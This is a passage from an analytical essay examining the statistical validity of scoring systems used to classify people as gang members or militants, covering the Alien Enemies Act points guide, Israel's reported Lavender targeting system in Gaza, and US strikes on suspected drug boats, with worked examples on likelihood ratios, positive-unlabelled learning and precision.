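Officers also misunderstood what the scores meant. Police records listed about 16% of people with a score as confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share at about 95%, and an intelligence officer said it was everyone. An officer who believed this would treat having a score as evidence of gang membership, when it showed only a recent arrest.

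Neither the police nor the RAND Corporation, the research institute that had evaluated the first version, evaluated versions two to five. Federal grants of $3.8 million had paid for the programme. When the money was about to run out, the department did not have a copy of the model, which was still with the university. The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

### The points guide for Tren de Aragua

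Tren de Aragua began as a prison gang in Venezuela. On 14 March 2025, President Trump declared that it was invading the United States and invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. According to Judge Elrod (2026) in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, the proclamation allowed the government to deport any Venezuelan citizen aged 14 or over who belonged to the gang, unless they were also a US citizen or permanent resident. Gang membership is harder to establish from documents than age or nationality, and the Justice Department instructed officers in a memo to determine it using a points table called the Alien Enemy Validation Guide.

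A lawyer for the deported men, Sarabia Roman (2025), in *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman*, filed a copy in court. It contains 20 kinds of evidence in six categories:

| Category | Evidence and points |
|---|---|
| Court outcomes | Conviction or civil penalty for activity related to the gang (10); court records that identify the person as a member (5) |
| Self-admission | Telling an officer, even unwittingly, for example in an intercepted call (10) |
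| Criminal conduct and information | Crime together with members (6); police or intelligence reports that identify the person as a member (4); credible witnesses (3); detailed press reports (2); doing business with the gang (2) |
| Documents and communications | Phone calls with known members about gang business (10); messages to or from known members, or several members' details in phone data (6); gang rules or membership certificates (6); suspicious payments (3) |
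| Symbolism | Tattoos denoting membership or loyalty (4); insignia or dress known to indicate allegiance (4); social media posts (2); graffiti (2); hand signs (2) |
| Association | Frequent close contact with known members (2); group photos with at least two of them (2); living with them (2) |

Officers had to classify anyone with 8 or more points as a member. At 6 or 7 points they could do so after consulting a supervisor and the agency's lawyers, and at 5 or fewer they were not supposed to. At least one scoring category had to involve conduct or information from the past five years. If all the points came from symbols and associations, officers had to consult a supervisor and the lawyers even at 8 or more points. This last rule is sensible because tattoos and photographs are weaker evidence than a conviction.

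But the rule is easy to satisfy without stronger evidence. Suppose a man shares a flat with a cousin who is a known member, and they text each other about the rent. The guide gives 2 points for living together and 6 for the messages, since read literally it covers any communication with a known member, for a total of 8. The extra consultation does not apply, because messages and associations are separate categories, though a supervisor still has to sign the form. Both items are there only because the two men are relatives who live together.

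A tattoo can also count twice. If one officer cited a man's tattoo in a report identifying him as a member, a second officer could score 4 points for the report and another 4 for the tattoo, enough to reach the threshold.

### How strong a four-point tattoo would have to be

Adding up points is valid if each point multiplies the odds of membership by the same factor. The form doesn't show how its designers chose the points, but we can work out what they imply. Suppose one in 100 of the men officers check is a member, and 8 points should mean a 90% probability of membership (the one in 100 and the 90% are invented). The evidence then has to raise the odds from 1:99 to 9:1, a factor of 891. A 4-point item has to multiply the odds by the square root of that, or about 30.

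A tattoo that scores 4 points would therefore have to be 30 times as common among members as among the other men whom officers check. If 60% of members had one, at most 2% of the others could have one. Even if one in ten of the men checked were members, the tattoo would need to be nine times as common among members.

An agency can't know whether a tattoo meets this standard without counting how often it appears among Venezuelans who don't belong to the gang. A sheet that the Border Patrol's gang unit in El Paso prepared in October 2023 shows tattoos that intelligence staff had seen on suspects, including AK-47 rifles, trains, stars on the shoulders, and a gas mask with the words "Real Hasta la Muerte". Those words are the title of an album by the Puerto Rican rapper Anuel AA, so a fan could easily have the same tattoo. The sheet doesn't say how many members or non-members have each tattoo,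 and the suspects' links to the gang were either "confirmed" or only "suspected".

The same unit did make an informal comparison for some other designs, and concluded that Chicago Bulls clothing, clocks and rose tattoos were typical of Venezuelan culture and not definite signs of membership. But The Daily Beast reported that a document from the Chicago office of Homeland Security Investigations, part of the same department, treated Chicago Bulls items as possible signs of the gang. The points guide doesn't specify which tattoos or clothes count, so a man in a Bulls shirt might receive 4 points from an officer who had read the Chicago document and none from one who had read the El Paso sheet.

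NBC News reported in March 2025 that experts did not consider the deported men's tattoos a reliable sign of gang membership. Tattoos can be useful evidence when a gang reserves a design for members and punishes outsiders who wear it, because hardly anyone outside the gang will then have one. Designs such as a train, a star or a rapper's slogan are not restricted in this way.

### The men sent to El Salvador

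On the weekend of 15 March 2025, the government flew 238 Venezuelans it accused of belonging to a gang to El Salvador's Terrorism Confinement Center. The main lawsuit over the Alien Enemies Act concerns 137 of them. The White House called the deported men "heinous monsters". According to Reason's *Deported for Innocent Tattoos?*, which cites CBS News, the administration said it had verified that all of them were connected to the gang. It did not publish the evidence at the time, and the immigration agencies did not answer the *Miami Herald*'s questions about how they selected the men.

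The newspaper spoke to the families of three of the men, and all three families denied any gang ties. Two said their relative had never faced a criminal charge anywhere. Officers arrested one of the men, Mervin Yamarte, while he was working in a Texas restaurant, and his sister recognised him in a video of prisoners having their heads shaved. Relatives may not know about a man's crimes or may hide them, so these accounts alone are weak evidence.

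Criminal records would help, but they can't settle whether a man was in the gang. A shoplifting conviction is almost no evidence of membership. An empty record is stronger evidence that he wasn't a member, particularly if he was supposed to be an active criminal, but new recruits may have one too. Under the guide, a man could reach 8 points without having a criminal record or even being accused of a crime.

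The government flew the men out without notice or any opportunity to challenge their removal (Associated Press, *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants deported to El Salvador prison*, 2026). According to the blank removal notice that Sarabia Roman filed with the guide, a person classified as a member had no right to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review. Without a hearing, which was the most likely way to find mistakes, a man could not explain his tattoo or show that the "known member" in a photograph was someone else.

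### What the courts have decided

On 15 March 2025 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the government to stop the deportations and told it verbally to turn the planes around. The planes continued to El Salvador, and the administration denies violating the order. On 7 April the Supreme Court lifted the order, ruling that detainees had to bring their challenges where they were held. But it also required the government to give them notice and enough time to go to court. On 19 April it blocked further removals under the Act from northern Texas.

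The law professor Vladeck concludes from the public evidence that the government has removed nobody under the Act since 15 March 2025. In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, held that the proclamation was unlawful because the gang's activities did not amount to an invasion or a "predatory incursion". The full court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, then dismissed the case as moot in August 2026. Elrod explains that by then the government had deported all three named plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. The dismissal leaves no binding ruling on whether the proclamation was lawful.

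One of the judges, James Ho, would have ruled for the government because he believed courts must defer to a president who declares an invasion. That argument could justify using the Act against the gang, but it does not help show that a particular man belongs to it.

Two other disputes were before the appeals court in Washington in the autumn of 2026. In February, after El Salvador had released the men to Venezuela, Boasberg had ordered the government to arrange for some of them to return at its expense and challenge their deportation. At a hearing on 25 September, two of the three appeal judges seemed doubtful that the men had a right to return, according to Associated Press. The men's lawyer said the administration had conceded that it gave them no due process. The government's lawyer argued that the courts had no jurisdiction over prisoners abroad and should not interfere in foreign affairs.

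The other dispute is about Boasberg's investigation into whether officials committed contempt of court by letting the planes continue. In April 2026 a panel ordered him to end it, but the full court set that decision aside (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit Grants En Banc Rehearing In Deportation Class Case*, 2026). At the full court's hearing on 29 September, many judges seemed sceptical of the government's position (Associated Press, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation flights*, 2026). The judges did not say in either case when they would rule.

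These appeals concern jurisdiction, procedure and the meaning of "invasion". If the men get hearings, a judge may finally examine the evidence that each of them belonged to the gang.

### How officials could test the guide

Chicago's list was easier to evaluate than the points guide because shootings are recorded, whereas no register shows who belongs to Tren de Aragua. Officials could still test the guide by collecting the files of men whose membership a court had established after a contested trial, removing the court records, and having officers score what remained. They could then score a random sample of Venezuelan men of the same ages from the same cities, most of whom would not be members. The first set of scores would give a miss rate, and the second would give an upper estimate of the false-positive rate.

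An even easier test is to have two officers score the same files independently. If one gives a man 9 points and the other gives him 4, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the truth about the man. The conflicting advice about Chicago Bulls clothing suggests that such disagreements would be fairly common.

Researchers in Chicago could also measure the effect of the list itself by comparing the people on it with people who had similar scores but were not. The points guide must have produced a similar comparison group, men with 6 or 7 points whom officers decided not to classify as members. The government could track those who stayed in the country and count how many were later charged with crimes committed with the gang. The police would have to investigate these men no more closely than other men, or their arrests would be as hard to interpret as the ones in Chicago.

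## Lavender: scoring the population of Gaza by likeness to known militants

The officers who used the Tren de Aragua guide added up points that somebody had set in advance. In Gaza, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, the army used a machine-learning system called Lavender to work out the points. They said it gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They also said that in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, the army relied almost completely on these scores to choose which suspected low-ranking militants to bomb. The army denies this.

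### Where the account comes from

The officers spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli sister publications, whose April 2024 investigation appears in full in Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024). All six had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. +972 also shared their accounts with the *Guardian*, according to Fortune (2024). But the officers are anonymous, and as the British defence think tank RUSI says in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems.

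Two senior officers had described a similar system before the war. One of them, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, published a book in 2021 under the name Brigadier General Y.S. It described a "target machine" that would rate people by their data and produce tens of thousands of targets, while humans would decide whether to attack. Human Rights Watch identifies him as Yossi Sariel.

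The second officer, known as Colonel Yoav, ran the unit's AI centre and gave a public talk in February 2023. *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, a trade-press report in Israel Defense, quotes him describing a system that "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. He said it helped find 200 new targets during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and that his unit updated it about 150 times during the operation. Human Rights Watch analysed the presentation and concluded that the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology.

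The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the *Guardian* in 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's talk, unless the army had stopped using his system or does not regard a ranking as a prediction. The army makes a narrower denial in its longer official account, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026. There it says that Lavender does not select targets autonomously, that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target, and that an analyst must always assess the evidence.

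*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, argues that the two accounts largely agree on what the tools do. A database can store a score next to a name, and officers in a hurry can skip the careful checks their army requires. The more important disagreement is about how officers used the system.

### Learning from known members and everyone else

Human Rights Watch says the tool described in the talk used positive-unlabelled learning. This method trains on known members and people of unknown status, so the army would not have needed a list of confirmed civilians.

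Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found a simple formula for doing this. A program can learn to predict whether somebody is *labelled*, meaning already on the list of known members, because the army knows that for everybody. If the known members are a random sample of all members, then:

*chance of being a member = chance of being labelled ÷ share of members who are labelled*

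To be labelled, a person must be a member and the army must have found them. If every member is equally likely to be found, a person's chance of being labelled is their chance of being a member multiplied by a constant, the chance that a member is found.

Suppose a city has 100,000 men, of whom 5,000 are members of an armed group, and the army knows 1,000 of the members, or 20%. Of the 10,000 men who use their phones heavily, 2,000 are members. If the known members are a random sample of all members, about 400 of them are heavy phone users, so about 4% of heavy users are known members. Dividing 4% by 20% gives the correct chance that a heavy user is a member, 20%.

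Human Rights Watch says the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That criticism is fair if the army could not justify the method's assumption in Gaza, but it is too harsh as a description of the mathematics, which is exact when the assumption holds.

The formula also needs the share of members who are labelled, which depends on how many members there are. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that the data alone cannot supply this number. Few people may be labelled because there are few members or because the army has found few of them, and the records look the same either way. According to the paper, the proposed solutions all attribute as many missing labels as possible to members nobody has found. In a war, this means assuming that there are as many hidden militants as the data allow.

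Elkan and Noto's own solution was to average the labelled people's predicted chances of being labelled. In a simulation where they had labelled 20% of the positive cases, this gave an estimate of 19.3%. But the method is only correct if no innocent person looks just like a member. In the invented city, 8,000 innocent men use their phones as heavily as 2,000 of the members do. A program that knew only whether a man was a heavy phone user would estimate that 2% of members had been labelled instead of 20%, and the army would conclude that the city had 50,000 members instead of 5,000.

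An army could avoid this by estimating the size of the group from other sources, such as captured documents. Any mistake in that estimate would affect every score. If the army believed that the city had 10,000 members, each man's estimated chance of membership would be twice the true one.

### When the known members were the easiest to watch

An army that watches phones is more likely to know about members who use them carelessly. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 known members are heavy phone users and only 100 are careful. The formula then gives these results:

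| Men in the invented city | Number | Members | Known members | Share labelled | Chance of membership by the formula | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy phone users | 10,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 9% | 45% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 0.11% | 0.6% | 3.3% |

The formula overestimates the chance that a heavy phone user is a member by more than a factor of two and underestimates everyone else's by a factor of six. The estimates still add up to 5,000 members, so comparing the total with an outside estimate would not reveal these errors. Most of the real members are in the second group, whom the formula rates as very unlikely to be members.

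Bekker and colleagues show how to correct for this when the army knows how likely it was to find each kind of member. It found 45% of the members who are heavy users and one in 30 of the careful members, so each careful member on the list should count as 30 people. The 100 known careful members then correctly stand for 3,000. To learn these rates from the data, however, the army must assume that a member's chance of being found depends on fewer traits than membership itself does. That assumption is risky when the army uses phone records both to find members and to score everyone else.

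The ranking is more robust than the percentages, since heavy phone users are more likely to be members. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field by Bekker and Davis (2018), describes a common situation in which members who look more like non-members are less likely to be labelled, and explains that the ranking remains correct in that case. An analyst could therefore use the score just to choose which file to read next, even if the percentages are badly wrong, but an officer who attacks everybody above a certain score is relying on the percentages too.

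The method is also difficult to test. Elkan and Noto tried it on 4,906 protein records and could measure its errors because biologists had identified by hand the 348 that belonged in their database. Wang, Wu and Li (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many newer methods rely on known negative cases to choose the best version of a model, although they are meant for situations where none exist. For Lavender, known negatives would be people the army had established were not militants, such as men it had investigated and cleared.

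### Civil defence workers among the labels

The formula assumes that everyone with a label is a member. One officer who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers.

Suppose the invented city's army goes back to its random sample of 1,000 known members but adds 200 of the city's 1,000 civil defence workers, because the armed group runs the ministry that employs them. Civil defence workers have a distinctive pattern of calls, so a program can easily recognise them. Now 20% of them are labelled, and dividing by 20% gives each of the 1,000 a 100% chance of being a member. This includes the 800 nobody labelled, and it happens even if none of the 1,000 has ever held a weapon.

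Statisticians can correct for some false labels. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, treat the labelled group as a mixture of true members and a small proportion of others, and estimate that proportion. But they assume that the mislabelled people are typical of all non-members. Rescue workers who drive towards explosions at night and call one another constantly aren't typical civilians, so the correction would probably treat them as a kind of member.

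### Three traits in a displaced population

The investigation quotes three examples from Sariel's book of traits that could raise a person's rating: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing addresses frequently. The book doesn't mention Lavender by name, so the army may have used different traits or given these little weight. But all three could have been informative in peacetime, and war would make each less so.

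Sharing a chat group with a known militant is weaker evidence of militancy when the group is large. If one person in 100 is a known militant and groups form at random, a family group of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one. A group of 200, such as displaced people might use to find water or missing relatives, has an 87% chance. Militants cluster together, so the figures would be lower for most groups. But innocent people become much more likely to share a group with a militant when families from different neighbourhoods end up in the same shelter and need the same information.

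Frequent phone changes are not evidence that someone is a militant when innocent people change phones as often as militants do, as with the aid group in the invented region. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time", one of the officers said. The likelihood ratio could fall below 1 if militants switch off their phones and leave them at home.

Phones also create an identity problem, because the army collects data on a phone and then bombs whoever has it. People in Gaza lost their phones or gave them to relatives, and the officers said Lavender sometimes marked someone using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B., a senior officer who had used the system, said most of its mistakes came from militants who had given their phones to a son, an older brother or a stranger. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person came home. If the phone had changed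 hands, the alert could lead them to the wrong family.

AT&T's method could be adapted to check for this. When a phone changes hands, the numbers it calls usually change too, so a sudden change in those numbers would be a reason to suspect a new owner. The check would work less well within a family, whose members call many of the same people, and B.'s examples of new owners include a son.

Frequent address changes lost most of their value as a sign of militancy within days. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, where more than a million of the territory's 2.3 million people lived, to leave within 24 hours. If they all obeyed, at least 43% of the population changed address at once. Even if every militant moved, militants could not have been much more than 2.3 times as likely as civilians to have moved. One move doesn't amount to frequent changes, but families had to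 keep moving as the war went on. By September 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, more than 60% of civilian homes had been destroyed or severely damaged. Militants hiding in tunnels may even have changed address less often than civilians.

Colonel Yoav's 150 updates suggest that his unit could work quickly, but to retrain the system on wartime behaviour, the army would have needed labelled examples from the war. Data on militants identified in 2022 would only have shown how militants behaved at that time.

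### What "90 percent" measured

According to the officers, Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had correctly identified 90% of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

Lavender's test was in one respect better than the NSA's, which had only seven labelled examples and no published check of the people it flagged. The staff sampled people Lavender had marked, so the result measures precision. With 300 people in the sample, sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 86% and 93%.

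The result is also plausible. An Israeli military intelligence database, discussed below, lists 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. That is about one resident in 48, compared with perhaps one courier per 55,000 phones in the NSA's search. When one person in 48 is a militant, 90% precision requires a likelihood ratio of about 425. If the army searched only adult men, and they are roughly a quarter of the population, a ratio of about 100 would be enough. AT&T's matching of returning customers probably achieved at least that ratio.

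The main doubt is about what the staff counted as correct. The investigation reports in one place that the sample measured affiliation with Hamas and in another that 10% of the people marked were not in its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and civil servants. Suppose the staff accepted 270 of 300 people as affiliated with Hamas, and 54 of those were police or civil defence workers. The system would have been 90% accurate about affiliation but only 72% accurate about fighters.

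If the staff looked at the same phone records and contacts that produced the score, they could easily have confirmed its mistakes. The investigation doesn't report what evidence they used, or whether they checked who was holding each phone. If 90% of the marked people were militants but only 85% (an invented figure) still had their phones, an attack guided by the phone would find a militant about 77% of the time.

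### Lowering the threshold

Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people at its peak, according to B., and the number kept changing with the score that officers required. He said that commanders constantly shouted for more targets: "In a day without targets, we attacked at a lower threshold." When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police and civil defence staff.

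A test at one threshold says little about a lower one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original threshold marks 20,000 people and 18,000 of them are militants, which is the reported 90%. Officers then lower it, and 17,000 more people appear, of whom 6,800 are militants:

| | People marked | Militants | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the original threshold | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90% |
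| Added by lowering it | 17,000 | 6,800 | 40% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 24,800 | 67% |

An officer who relied on the test result would overestimate the precision of the whole list by 23 percentage points. His error would be larger for the people he attacks on a quiet day. He has already attacked the people with the highest scores, so the next man on the list comes from the second row and has a 40% chance of being a militant.

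Precision could also have fallen even if the threshold had stayed the same. The staff checked the sample about a week after the evacuation order, when most of the data behind the scores probably still described life before the war. Each later update to the system or to the list of known militants also made the system slightly different from the version they had tested. Checking a new random sample of the people about to be attacked every week would have shown whether precision was still 90%. Nobody has reported that the army did this.

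### Twenty seconds to approve a target

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He listened to check that the voice was male, because the military wings have no women members, and called himself "a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 marked people are militants, all of them men, and that half of the 100 people marked by mistake are women. The check would remove those 50 women and raise precision from 90% to about 95%. Half is probably too high, because most of the mistaken targets that the officers described were men, such as sons, brothers and police officers. If only ten of the 100 were women, precision would rise to just 91%. Age did not rule people out as targets either, since one officer said that Lavender had marked some minors.

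Review can add a lot when it brings in new evidence, as it does when German border police meet a passenger. The voice check adds one fact, which doesn't help distinguish a militant from his brother. Giving each name a full hour would have taken 100 analysts about 46 eight-hour days. One officer argued that there is no time in war to incriminate every target, and that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. But most of these people were not attacking anyone when they were bombed at home, and the army could have reviewed fewer names more carefully.

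The officers' strongest defence of Lavender came from B., who said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that angry people make worse choices. To find out, the army would have to check a random sample of human-selected targets the way it checked Lavender's, and no such comparison is public.

The army says its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to attack. Opinio Juris reports the claim that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations more carefully in a "target room" and sometimes reject them. According to a *Washington Post* report carried by NZ Herald, the army also said its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to bystanders.

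A later reviewer can catch a misidentification only if the file includes evidence about identity. A lawyer who sees that a marked man is at home with six relatives can judge the harm to the relatives without learning that he inherited his phone and may have been misidentified. Senior Israeli officers disagreed about whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by the Jerusalem Post. The army could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many of Lavender's suggestions its analysts rejected, and why.

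### The database of dead fighters

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, published figures from a classified Israeli military intelligence database. In May 2025 the database listed 47,653 militants, 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If that count includes all 8,900 militants recorded as certainly or probably dead, about 83% of the dead were not listed militants.

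The true share of fighters may be higher. Sources familiar with the database said it leaves out militants whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without being members. It also leaves out Hamas politicians, whom Israel considers legitimate targets. On the other hand, the Health Ministry probably missed many deaths. The publications had only totals, without names, and could not verify the captured documents on which the list was reportedly based.

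Even so, this is a much better count than the ones it replaced. An older estimate of 17,000 dead militants had no list of names and relied largely on commanders' field reports. One intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". *Haaretz* found that of 200 people whom the army had announced as terrorists killed in one area, only ten could be verified as Hamas members. Like the reported American rule of counting military-age men as combatants, such field reports would have made bad labelled examples.

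The 83% figure covers everybody who died in the war, including people killed in ground fighting and people who were near a target, so it does not measure Lavender's accuracy. If every attack had hit the right militant and killed five other people, 17% of the dead would have been militants, the same share as in the database. A system that often chose the wrong man could have produced the same share if he was alone when he was attacked.

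The database could still provide the best available test of Lavender. The army could check how many of the people Lavender marked in October 2023 are among the 47,653 names. If the list really comes from the armed groups' own membership records, it is independent of phone behaviour, which may not have been true of the original sample check. The share of marked people who are on the list would estimate Lavender's precision, and the share of listed people it had not marked would estimate its miss rate. Members who joined later or were missing from the captured documents would need to be handled separately, but the army has both sets of names and could compare them quickly.

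The army confirmed that the database exists. In its first response, to +972 and Local Call, it described the count as a complex intelligence process and did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the *Guardian* asked about the same data, it said it wanted to rephrase its answer and called the figures incorrect, without giving others.

### What the law requires of a score

Human Rights Watch and the Israeli army agree that armed forces may attack members of an organised armed group and civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Human Rights Watch objects that Lavender reverses the presumption that people are civilians, because it gives everyone a degree of suspicion based on behaviour that is usually lawful. It concludes that positive-unlabelled learning is not an adequate tool for identifying lawful targets. The army replies that the law applies to the analyst's decision,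 and that the analyst cannot rely on the database alone.

If the army's description of its practice is accurate, the score is a lead and the legal question is about the evidence collected afterwards. In the officers' account, however, the person approving the target considered only the score and a voice. IEMed (2025), a yearbook from a Mediterranean policy institute, is closer to the officers' account than to the "database" description. It describes Lavender as helping to create profiles of human targets, which the army then analyses and may attack.

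As Heller noted about drone strikes, international law sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be. Some lawyers might accept a 90% chance that a man is a militant, but at 40% he is more likely a civilian. If officers lowered the threshold without measuring precision again, they could not know whether a target was more likely a militant or a civilian.

An uncertain identification also affects proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. Suppose every attack killed 15 bystanders. At 90% precision, about 17 civilians would die for each militant killed, including the men marked by mistake. At 40%, the number would be 39 under the same limit. The army denies setting such limits by category and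 says it assesses every strike individually. An individual assessment would have to include the chance that the target is not a militant.

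## US strikes on suspected drug boats, 2025 and 2026

In the early hours of 2 September 2025, an American aircraft fired a missile at a speedboat carrying 11 men in the Caribbean Sea. Two survived and drifted on the wreckage for about 45 minutes, until another missile killed them. The attack began a campaign against boats that the Trump administration says carry drugs.

The Intercept's *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (2026) counts 68 attacks in the first year, 50 of them in the Pacific. On 30 November 2026, a strike in the Caribbean killed six people. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that it was the 73rd attack the military had disclosed, and that it brought the death toll to 246 by the Associated Press's count and 249 by United Press International's. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat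 in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reports that a strike on 5 December killed two more people, bringing the total to at least 248.

The official announcements are nearly identical. In *Lethal Kinetic Strike, Dec. 29, 2025* (2025), for example, U.S. Southern Command says that intelligence confirmed the boat was on a known trafficking route and engaged in trafficking, and that two "male narco-terrorists" died. Fishing crews and passenger boats may use the same waters, so the route alone is weak evidence, and the claim of trafficking depends almost entirely on intelligence that the command does not describe. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026) report for CNN that the administration has published no evidence that any of the boats carried drugs or that their crews had ties to cartels.

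The US Coast Guard stops suspected drug boats in the same waters, searches them and records what it finds, which gives outsiders an unusually good comparison for the strikes.

### Who counts as a target

In October 2025 Pentagon officials briefed members of the House Armed Services Committee. The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* quotes Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the committee, who said the officials told her they did not need to identify the people on a boat before attacking it. They only had to show a connection to a "designated terrorist organization" or an affiliate of one. The list of these organisations is secret.

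*Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for a human rights group that opposes the strikes, collects other accounts of the rules. The military's order reportedly requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males on board are members or affiliates of a listed group, a lower standard than the "near-certainty" Obama required for drone strikes. Jacobs said that an affiliate could be up to three steps away from a member. In June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine revealed that the military uses three targeting criteria. He was not allowed to disclose them, but said that evidence of drugs on the boat was not one of them.

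In a small place, three steps of contact can reach most people. Suppose a gang member in a coastal town of 30,000 people has 100 contacts, each of them adds 20 new people, and each of those adds another ten (all invented figures). The three steps then reach 22,100 people, or 74% of the town. Even if they reached every other gang member, being within three steps would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 as evidence of membership.

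After the first strike, President Trump wrote that the 11 dead were "positively identified" members of the gang Tren de Aragua. In later briefings, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026), the Pentagon said that one was a member of a listed group and the other ten were affiliates. Both officials had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might make someone an affiliate. If their account is right, Trump's claim was true of at most one of the 11.

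In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said that intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are". But The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* cites seven government officials who said the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. Wilson may have meant that intelligence confirmed what the men were doing rather than their names.

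### The government's case

The administration has told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people it kills are unlawful combatants. In the official news article *Pentagon Provides Update on Operation Southern Spear*, Olay (2025) reports Wilson's statement that the strikes protect the homeland, comply with the law of armed conflict, and have the approval of military and civilian lawyers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that seizing drugs doesn't work because cartels plan to lose about 2% of their cargo.

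The detailed legal argument is in a classified Justice Department opinion. Officials familiar with it told The Intercept that it treats the drugs as the military target because selling them raises money for the cartels (*Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs*, 2025). The people on board would then be collateral damage, and the military would have to weigh their deaths against the advantage of destroying the cargo.

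The opinion depends on what the boat is carrying, whereas the targeting rules that members of Congress described depend on whether the people aboard have a connection to a listed group. These tests can give different results, because a gang member's boat may have no drugs on it and a boat full of cocaine may belong to smugglers with no connection to any listed group. The secret criteria may still include behaviour that suggests drugs, since the general in charge of Southern Command told Congress that targeting also takes account of what a boat has been seen doing.

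Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that there is no armed conflict, so human rights law applies and allows intentional lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life. On this view, it is illegal to kill even a proven smuggler who threatens nobody, and a lower error rate would not make the strikes lawful. The error rate is still relevant to the administration's claim that everyone it killed was a narco-terrorist.

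Some of the best evidence for the government's factual claims comes from its critics. Most of the officials who spoke to The Intercept, including lawmakers who had attended briefings, believed the boats were involved in illicit trafficking, not simply fishing. Rubio also told senators that US forces had called off strikes several times because a target didn't meet the criteria or there was doubt.

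### What the Coast Guard found on 212 boats

Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, asked the Coast Guard how often its suspicions were wrong. The reply, reproduced by Malashenko (2025) in *Fact Check*, covers boats heading towards the United States that the Coast Guard stopped between 1 September 2024 and 7 October 2025. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the Coast Guard's counts.

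| Where | Boats stopped | No contraband | 95% interval | No contraband and no apparent federal crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waters | 212 | 41 (19.3%) | 15–25% | 24 (11.3%) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20.3%) | 12–31% | 11 (15.9%) |
| Off Venezuela (included in the Caribbean) | 14 | 3 (21.4%) | 8–48% | 2 (14.3%) |

The Coast Guard did not use lethal force against any of these boats. It used non-lethal force 105 times to warn or disable boats that refused to comply.

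The 19.3% is one minus the precision, not the false-positive rate, which depends on how many innocent boats were at sea. If there were 20,000 (an invented figure) and all 41 empty boats were innocent, the false-positive rate would be about 0.2%. The letter gives no miss rate because nobody knows how many smugglers got through.

Malashenko wrote the fact-check because a widely shared post had reversed a figure from Paul. The post claimed that only 21% of the boats off Venezuela had drugs, whereas Paul had said that 21% had none. Malashenko calls Paul's number a slight miscalculation of the overall 19%, but Paul was describing the 14 boats off Venezuela, for which 21% is correct.

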